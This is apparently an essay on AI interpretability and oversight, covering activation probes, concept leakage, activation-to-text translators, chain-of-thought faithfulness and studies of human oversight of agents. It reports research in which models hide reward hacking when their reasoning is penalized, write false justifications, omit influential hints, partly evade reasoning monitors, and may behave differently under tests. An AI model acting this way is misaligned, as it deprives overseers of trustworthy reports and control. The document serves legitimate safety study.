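Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, argue that learned systems need a symbolic interface whether or not they use symbols internally. They think having people learn the system's own representations would be a poor way to design our future. People and machines could also exchange raw data, such as video clips or images with the important regions highlighted, but this takes far too much mental effort when a task has many steps. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore want the system to give explanations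 and take advice in words that already mean something to its users.

Their proposal leaves the system's decision-making unchanged and adds a simpler symbolic model beside it. In one of the group's projects, a user asks why the system chose one plan over another. The user has supplied a set of concepts, each with a classifier trained on examples with and without it. The software then samples the opaque system's behavior and looks for rules it can state in those concepts. A warehouse robot, for instance, might explain a detour by saying it can't enter an aisle when the floor is wet.

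Someone first has to supply a vocabulary of symbols, which can come from users, developers or documents about the field. Each symbol then needs grounding. For the symbol "wet", this means a classifier that detects what the user would call wet. Kambhampati and colleagues admit that any grounding a system learns will be "noisy at best".

The vocabulary will also usually be incomplete. Suppose the robot avoids the aisle because of glare in its camera, and nobody supplied a concept for glare. The group's software can detect a missing concept when it finds no explanation. But wet floors cause glare, so "wet" would explain most of the detours, and the software might never search for another explanation. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a similar risk when a system interprets people's demonstrations, and suggest that it should always keep some uncertainty about its conclusions. If the system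 is better than people at the task, they may have no word for what it is doing, and it would have to teach its users new concepts.

Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that symbols meant for people "need not mirror the internal computation". Older AI programs computed with symbols because computers were too weak for anything richer. Learned models need explicit symbols less, but people still need them because human memory and attention have hardly changed. Sun imagines an intersection where every car drives itself. The cars can coordinate without a traffic light, but a pedestrian, who can't inspect the cars' computations, still needs one.

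A traffic light gives self-driving cars a rule. Pedestrians can rely on it without knowing how the cars work, provided that the designers make the cars obey it. An operator can also use symbols to set limits, such as "no emails without approval", and ordinary software can enforce them. But a sign on the car that reads "pedestrian detected" reports the car's state. If it merely comes on whenever the car slows down, it will usually be right, but it will mislead someone who steps out while the car is slowing for a speed bump.

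*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez et al., 2026) finds a similar difference in existing systems that combine learning with symbols. It is apparently easier to give such a system symbols than to get an explanation from it. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, can accept new lemmas from a user and produces proofs that a computer can check, but it can't explain why it proposed a particular lemma.

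A readout of a model's state is transparent only if it matches that state, and it is useful to an operator mainly if the state affects what the model does. Researchers can test both conditions, at least partly.

### From activations to a dashboard

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, a chatbot dashboard that shows what LLaMa2Chat-13B represents about its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

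The team first needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew, so they had two language models role-play 13,900 conversations. After the last message in each, they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the activations at that sentence's final token.

They then trained probes. A probe is a small formula that gives each activation a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. With three made-up activations (2, −1 and 0.5) and weights of 0.9, 0.4 and −1, the calculation is

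score = 2 × 0.9 + (−1) × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.9

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.9)) ≈ 0.71

Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the known labels. The best probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time on role-played conversations held back from training. The dashboard shows the top category for each attribute beside the chat, with a confidence percentage.

A probe can detect information that the model contains but never uses, so the last step is to change the state and check whether the model's behavior changes too. In the small example, adding the weights to the activations raises the probe's score by 1.97 and its probability to about 0.95. The arithmetic guarantees this increase even if the model never uses those activations, so the test is whether the chatbot's answers change.

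Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each attribute and had the chatbot answer them with its internal state pushed in opposite directions, such as toward "male" and toward "female". Another model, GPT-4, correctly identified which answer was which for 93 to 100 percent of the questions. Some effects were unpleasant. The chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the team set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

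The weights that worked best for reading were not the best for control. The reading probes changed the answers less reliably (80 to 93 percent) than separate control probes, which the team trained on the activations at the end of the user's message. So the number on the dashboard and the state its buttons change are closely related but probably not identical.

Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used the chatbot to plan a party outfit, a trip and an exercise program. After six turns, the dashboard was right about their age, gender and education 78 percent of the time, well below its accuracy on role-played users. Averaged over all turns, it was right 70 percent of the time for men and 59 percent for women.

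These figures measure whether the dashboard described the user correctly, but an operator also needs to know whether it correctly describes the chatbot's internal state. One man's dashboard listed him as female while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, so the display was wrong about him but apparently right about the model's state. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases. They couldn't directly measure how accurately the dashboard showed the model's state, because there is no independent record of what the model represents.

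With the controls, participants also saw differences in the answers that they would not have seen in an ordinary chat. One participant asked for a 10-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his status to low, and got an 8-day one. A woman found that she got better answers when she set her gender to male. Without the dashboard she would have seen only the answers given to her as a woman, much like the Facebook users who didn't know about the missing posts.

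But the dashboard shows only the attributes that the team thought to include. They wanted a non-binary category for gender but dropped it because the role-played conversations and the resulting probes confused it with sexual orientation. If the chatbot also changed its answers according to a user's nationality, the dashboard would not show it.

### When concepts leak

A designer can also choose the concepts first and build a model that has to use them. In a concept bottleneck model, one part predicts named concepts from the input, and another part makes the decision from those concepts alone. A model for knee X-rays might score "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint", then use only these two scores to grade the arthritis. A doctor who disagrees about the spurs can correct that score and see the grade change. A display of the concept scores seems sufficient because the decision depends on nothing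 else.

The weakness is that the scores are usually decimals. If training rewards the first part of the model for helping the final decision, that part may learn to score spurs at 0.62 for images from one hospital and 0.64 for images from another, because patients at the second hospital tend to be sicker. The doctor reads both scores as "probably spurs", but the second part of the model treats them differently. Researchers call this concept leakage, and it is the same problem as with HOLD, even though this model was designed to be readable.

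Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If the doctor changes 0.62 to 1, she erases the hidden clue about the hospital, and the grade may change for a reason unrelated to spurs. The designer can force each score to be yes or no, so that it can carry much less hidden information. But this often makes the model less accurate, because its named concepts don't include all the information the task requires.

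### Naming what the model has learned

Researchers can instead look for patterns in the activations and name them afterwards. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few patterns, called features, in a large dictionary. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so nothing requires a feature to mean anything to a person. Someone has to look at the texts where a feature is most active and write a label. Dictionaries can have millions of features, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents software that uses language models to write and score the labels.

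A common test of a feature's label is whether it predicts where the feature will be active. A label can pass this test by naming something that often occurs alongside what the feature responds to. For example, the label "wet" might pass for a feature that responds to glare, because wet surfaces often produce glare. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers came to doubt their early labels. A feature they had labeled "God" might also respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

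Changing a feature is a better test of its label. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature labeled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the labels had been wrong, the swap would probably have failed. But the analysis took a lot of human effort for a single question, and the features belonged to a substitute model trained to imitate the original.

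Even when the labels are good, there can be too many to read. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about matters like syntax. They averaged the model's activations over a whole message before looking for features. In one test, a small model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and answered 95. The most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic. The most active averaged feature was more relevant to an overseer, because it concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

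The averaged features lost some detail. An AI judge preferred them as a complete description of a message 77 percent of the time, but it picked the right message from ten only 74 percent of the time when using them, compared with 95 percent when using ordinary features.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that a model's own parts are easier to name than most researchers think. Many had turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to combine unrelated concepts. Cammarata thinks the combinations mostly make sense. For example, one neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative direction) have one main function.

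In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons in an older model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that the jump to 90 percent isn't a like-for-like comparison, and Cammarata says the figure depends on what counts as one job. If the 90 percent figure is roughly right, finding a vocabulary becomes much easier. But an operator would still face something like the panel of ten lamps, with vastly more lamps, and would need another layer of symbols to understand what they mean together.

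### Translating activations into text

A probe gives a single value for a question that someone chose in advance. *LatentQA* describes how to train a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which introduces a method that needs no questions.

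The method uses two modified copies of the model. One turns a set of activations into a few short passages of text, and the other predicts the original activations from that text alone. Training rewards the first copy for text that makes the prediction more accurate. This reward alone wouldn't guarantee readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalized the first copy for drifting too far from that style.

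They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean)

A score of 1 means perfect rebuilding, and 0 means the text was no help. The translators for three Claude models each covered a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scored 0.6 to 0.8. So even an entirely correct translation leaves out a good deal.

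The text could also carry hidden information if the two copies developed a private code in the choice or order of words. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the translations, shuffled their parts and put them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The most convincing result came from a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages. In one transcript, the translations mentioned Russian well before the message contained any obvious cue. The team therefore suspected that some of the training data paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language, and they found such data when they looked.

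Altering the model's state gave a more modest result. The team gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyme, which ended in "grab it", and the translation at that point mentioned a rabbit. They edited the translation to be about a mouse, had the second copy convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, so the translation was clearly but loosely connected to what the model wrote next.

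### How accurate are the translations?

The translations often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one translation named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and they advise reading the translations for themes. They also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the translations of neighboring tokens.

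*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in four translators Anthropic had released for open models. An AI judge split each translation into claims and checked them against the text the model had read. A judge that saw only the translation also answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, and picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

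| Model | Claims that the text contradicted or didn't support | Correct answers about the text | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 79% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 85% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76% | 86% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 83% | 99% |

So the translations carry a lot of correct information in sentences that are mostly false or unsupported. For example, a singer's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell in one text, and the translation contained three wrong names, but a reader could still tell that the text was about someone's real name.

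Further training doesn't seem to fix this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as rebuilding improved. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased. The two teams used different models and measures, so their results don't flatly contradict each other.

Part of the problem is that the training can fail to reward useful partial information, as Lek and colleagues point out. Suppose the activations are equally likely to point north, south, east or west. Text that rules out north and south is informative, but the average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four. The second copy's best guess is therefore no better than before, and the text gets no extra reward. Lek and colleagues devised another form of training that can reward such text. It limited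 the growth in unsupported claims but did not eliminate them.

The figures in the table probably overstate how often the translations are wrong about the model. The claim that the writer of the English message was Russian, for example, had no support in the message but seems to have been correct about the model's state. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which each claim must be true of the activations themselves. This standard still doesn't cover how the model uses those activations.

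Šekrst and Geld raise a more basic objection. Successful rebuilding shows that a text identifies the model's state, but a text can do this without describing the state correctly, just as a postal address identifies a house without saying what it looks like. Their main example is the claim by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that the translations can detect a belief the model doesn't put into words. The claim is based on the translations for Opus 4.6, where mentions of being tested were more common during safety tests than in real use, and became less common after researchers made the tests more realistic.

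Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing only "this prompt looks artificial" would have changed in the same way. They are right that these results can't distinguish such a state from one that represents a test. The difference matters to an overseer because a model that only registers an odd prompt may behave as it would anywhere else, but one that represents the situation as a test may behave well only until the test is over.

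A translator would be more useful if it indicated its confidence in each answer. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, studied translators that answer questions about activations and normally give no measure of confidence. The translators had to recover a secret word that researchers had trained into a model but that never appeared in its output. The best of five ways to estimate confidence was to give the translator a list of possible words and have it score each one. This works only if the overseer can list the possible answers in advance, so she again needs a vocabulary.

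### Monitors and gauges

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts and explain how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving tractable, but the translations are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar shift, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

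Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their translators "a convenient interface", which seems about right. They mostly use the text to form a hypothesis, then check it by slower means such as searching the training data. An investigator with a week can work this way even if most of the details in the text are false. A monitor can too, if someone follows up its alarms and other safeguards cover what it misses. But an operator who has ten seconds to decide whether to stop an AI agent can't search the training data first, so she needs a reading that is reliable enough to act on without checking.

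Lindsey considers better monitors of activations increasingly urgent because overseers have so far relied in large part on models' written reasoning, and newer models can solve harder problems without writing it out.

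## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. It is in ordinary language, so an overseer can read it without a probe or a translator. If a user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimeters, the model may first write that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13, and then that the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), who give this example in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that such text can't explain a model's answer unless someone has checked it in other ways.

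The model produces this text one token at a time. To choose a token, it passes numbers through a fixed series of layers. It then adds the token to the text and starts again at the first layer. So when it adds up the three sides, its input includes the 13 it wrote earlier, which may affect what it writes next.

Companies train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. In the simplest version of this training, nobody grades the reasoning, and it stays readable mostly because the model first learned to write from human text.

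### When the reasoning has to be in the text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why written reasoning is sometimes a necessary part of the computation. In most language models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token. A model with 80 layers can do roughly 80 steps in a row, each using the result of the one before, and any longer chain has to pass through the text.

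This guarantees that a long calculation leaves something in the text, but people may not be able to understand it, and other relevant reasoning may be missing. A short calculation doesn't need the text. For example, the triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 is so common in textbooks that a model may well have the answer before it writes anything.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes by which information can get from the question to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one direct. Both are available because the model can still read the question when it writes the answer.

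Barez and colleagues give examples where a model's written reasoning differs from its calculation. A model may write that a triangle's third side is 16, then use the correct 13 in the next step without mentioning the mistake. In another case, researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. It combined several calculations, including something like looking up "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When they asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. The model wrote this explanation after answering, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer.

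Such differences arise partly because a model does many calculations in parallel, while text is a single sequence. Barez and colleagues call reasoning "faithful" if it includes all the important causes of the answer and correctly describes how they led to it. Like Heymann and Degani's displays, a faithful text can leave out most of the detail.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't list all the causes of an answer, so they add one themselves. They record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask the question again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. The score is the percentage of switched answers where the reasoning mentions the hint, so 12 mentions in 30 switches is a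 score of 40 percent.

The best-known use of this test is *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic. The study used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average, so an overseer can't assume that longer reasoning is more likely to disclose what influenced the answer.

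In another experiment, the Anthropic researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. Instead, they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report on this research.

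Newer results vary much more. Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using the same kinds of hint. The share of influential hints that the models mentioned ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

These percentages depend on the scoring method and the kind of hint. In earlier work, Young scored the same 10,276 cases with three automatic methods, and the overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. In a logic-puzzle study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. So an operator can't tell from a model's score on this test how often its reasoning will be complete in her own work.

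### Is an omission the same as a false explanation?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the test counts an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. The professor's opinion might lead a model to think of good arguments for C, write them down and choose C because of them. Those arguments would have contributed to the answer even though the model never mentioned the professor.

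One study tested three small models by giving them hints. In at least 80 percent of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the model's written reasoning didn't mention it. The reasoning in those cases was then replaced with three dots. In many of the setups, this changed the answer more than 20 percent of the time, so the text had some influence on the answer. In a different test, researchers made a model unlearn single steps of its reasoning. For one model, at least half of the texts they could test contained a step that affected the answer.

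Each model also answered the same question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the hint rose to almost 90 percent for one model but stayed below 50 percent for the other two. When the hint was in metadata or a pattern of black squares, extra attempts hardly raised that chance.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that the hint test alone can't show that the written steps are false. But if an operator reads four good arguments for C and nothing about the professor, she doesn't know that the model would have chosen B without him. The display may be accurate, but it is insufficient if she needs to know whether he influenced the answer. Running the model 16 times doesn't help much either, since she wouldn't know which of the 16 texts to believe.

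Some explanations are also false. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backward from the hint and made up an intermediate value to fit.

### When training changes the text

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) explain why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Their example is a training run where a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

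Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run with a penalty on the model's reasoning, which was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

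If shortcuts rose by 26 percent, as the signs of them did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The valve light at Three Mile Island was wrong, but unlike a language model's written reasoning, it was not being adjusted by a training process that could make it look reassuring. Training adjusts the same network that takes the shortcuts and writes about them. The penalty falls if the network stops taking shortcuts or just stops mentioning them, and in the second case it still gets the reward for a high score. Once training has penalized the text, fewer mentions of shortcuts are weak evidence that behavior has improved. Google could see what had happened because it also examined the solutions.

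OpenAI found in 2025 that strong training pressure on a model's reasoning can teach it to hide its intent and keep misbehaving. Companies now try to avoid such pressure, but they keep applying it by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose reasoning had affected their rewards in some training runs. The company found no clear harm to its ability to monitor the models but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the safety group Redwood Research thought this evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra worry the news would otherwise have caused. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar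 mistake at Anthropic, where a technical error exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward calculation and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Training can also make a model more open about what influenced its answer. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, first trained a model to say when a hint had influenced it, then rewarded it for following new hints to wrong answers. By the end, it mentioned their influence up to 94 percent of the time, and only 6 percent of its responses were undetected hacks, compared with 88 percent without the initial training. This is encouraging, but the new hints were still given in the prompt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training for one measure of faithfulness may not improve a model on others.

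### How far should an overseer rely on it?

Korbak and colleagues want developers to use written reasoning to catch misbehavior, alongside other safety methods. The reasoning doesn't have to be a complete explanation for this to work. If a coding agent writes "Let's hack" before it tampers with a test, a monitor can raise an alarm even if the text doesn't show why the model chose that plan.

They give two reasons why a model might write down a harmful plan. The model may tend to think out loud, which is useful but could change, or the task may be too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps. They think many of the most serious harms, such as sabotage that avoids detection, would probably need this much planning, but they say this is an open question.

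They call the opportunity fragile because developers could lose it in several ways. More reinforcement learning might make the text less like readable English. Training might also change the reasoning directly, if developers grade it, or indirectly, if they grade only the final answers, since the same network writes both. New architectures might let a model reason at length without writing text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tested a model that drafts whole blocks of text at once and found it about as easy to monitor as its ordinary counterpart, possibly because it still wrote the blocks in order.

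Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning is useful for monitoring, but they object to the common practice of treating it as an explanation. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, and 21.7 percent relied on the text as a true account of the model's reasoning. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did. They also doubt that better models will solve the problem, because a more capable model may only write more plausible explanations.

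For quick decisions, the evidence mostly supports their caution. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared models with their written thinking turned on and off, and the verdict on the model's response was the same for 70 to 97 percent of prompts. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a finding that readouts of a model's internal state, taken before it writes any reasoning, predict its use of hints as accurately as a monitor that reads the whole text does.

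Researchers could decide between the two views by testing whether a model can carry out a long, difficult and harmful task while keeping its plan out of the text. They could choose tasks that the model fails without written reasoning, give it a motive to hide its aim, and measure how often it succeeds and how often a monitor catches it. If success drops sharply whenever the model hides its aim, Korbak and colleagues are right about the tasks that matter most. If it doesn't, reasoning that looks harmless is weak evidence that the model is safe.

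The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes early tests in which models had to follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3 percent of the time in long texts, and most models succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 wrote the forbidden word "XOR", noticed the mistake, and then used the word four more times. But Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is far better at this than other models, and avoiding a word is not the same as hiding a plan. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* addresses hiding more directly. It reports that the model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. This is roughly what Korbak and colleagues would predict, though a more capable model might lose less performance.

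A monitor can also read the reasoning and still draw the wrong conclusion. Exame reports that in a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's work for violations. It missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or explain the difference, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Other tests have found that seeing the reasoning helps. But in this simulation, the reasoning may have made some violations sound justified, much as explanations led some airline pilots to check proposed diversions less.

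### Summaries of the reasoning

Users often can't read a model's original reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, the apps from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed a summary, while those from DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the original text. The company controls what goes into a summary, partly to spare users too much text and partly to keep sensitive material from leaking.

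A summary can omit or misstate part of the reasoning. For example, if a model mentioned the deciding factor in its reasoning 80 percent of the time, and the summary kept 90 percent of those mentions, the user would learn of it only 72 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9). A similar loss occurs between a model's reasoning and its visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) looked at 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model. In 55.4 percent, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in another 11.8 percent it acknowledged the hint in neither. A summary might omit less than an answer does, since it is meant to describe the reasoning, but a user who sees only the summary can't check it against the reasoning.

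Showing everyone the original reasoning also has a drawback. Companies might train the model to write reasoning that looks safe and doesn't embarrass them, which could make it useless for monitoring. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation about whether to show it. If users see a summary instead, a company can clean up the summary and leave the reasoning unchanged. That helps the company's own monitors, but an operator who has to decide whether to stop the system may need the original.

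## Do people overseeing AI agents through an interface notice their errors?

The overseer of an AI agent usually sees its written reasoning alongside its plans, past actions and requests for permission. Magentic-UI, a free research prototype from Microsoft, is a fairly typical example. Its agent can browse the web, write code and handle files. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe the interface and the reasons for its design in *Magentic-UI*.

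Suppose a user wants to book a shuttle to work. She types the request, and the system replies with a plan whose steps she can edit. The agent starts only when she accepts the plan. One half of the screen then lists its actions in words, and the other half shows its web browser, which she can take over at any time. The system also saves screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens the matching one. The agent needs her approval before it completes the booking. When it finishes, it writes a final answer, which she can check by going back through the steps or asking questions. A side panel lists her other tasks and marks those waiting for her.

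Many of these choices reduce the attention the user needs to give. When the agent completes a step, the screen folds its actions under one heading. The agent asks the user for help only after other attempts have failed. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the plans in ordinary language because plans written as programs, though more flexible, would be harder to understand. They had no clear signal for when an agent should interrupt its user, so they chose the rule by trying the system out. They also expect people to run several agents at once, and think the main limit will be how many a person can oversee.

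### Three items in the cart

Most of what the agent does appears somewhere on this screen, but people still have to find the errors in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find these errors, with 12 participants in each. All the participants worked at a large technology company and knew something about AI agents.

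In the first study, participants gave Magentic-UI three tasks at the same time: put a pizza in an online cart, list a website's tuna appetizers, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, along with five of ten appetizer lists and ten of twelve aquarium answers.

In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two. The valve light at Three Mile Island was wrong in much the same way, because it showed the command sent to the valve, not the result. Here, though, the participant could have seen the actual cart in the browser.

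The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price for a child and used an estimate. Three people noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. To claim residency, the agent would have had to tick a box on the aquarium's website, and that omission is hard to notice in a list of actions.

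Some people noticed a problem but didn't act on it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway.

### Reasonable steps, wrong answers

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. People saw a finished task with one of these summaries and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also open the full log.

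| Summary | What it shows | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | the agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | a written answer with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | a checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps seemed logical, but an agent can visit the right pages in the right order and still copy the wrong number from one of them. The flowchart showed the order of the steps clearly and made this kind of mistake easy to miss. But each summary came with its own three tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

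The third study tested a new screen that combined the best ideas. The screen showed a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross beside each requirement, and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant place in the log and screenshots. Twelve new people judged four finished tasks with this screen and four with a copy of the original. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

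When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new screen, compared with 271 with the old one (Hedges' *g*, a measure of effect size, was −0.65). Overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 percent (*g* = 0.18). When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new screen, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the old one (*g* = 0.85).

The accuracy gain was two more correct judgments out of 48. The averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen, so the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. With the new screen, people were more confident about the errors they missed than about the ones they caught (4.8 against 4.2).

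With 12 participants, the estimates of these effects are imprecise. The range of plausible values for the gain in speed includes zero, and the range for the extra confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the screens. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life.

The check marks may explain some of the extra confidence, because a column of green marks is easy to take as proof. The researchers placed the marks according to the agent's own log, so a requirement that the log wrongly recorded as met still got one. One participant reasoned that the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense, so the results must be correct.

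### Code that passes its checks

Overseers have better tools in programming, because they can run the agent's work and see what it does. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. The team included Pattie Maes, who argued for software agents in the 1997 debate with Shneiderman.

Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each did six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. All participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

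Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They handed over faulty code in the other 43 cases, and in 34 of those (79 percent) they rated their confidence that it met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the required checks, but what they did often couldn't have revealed the defect. For example, one program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge would not necessarily expose this error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

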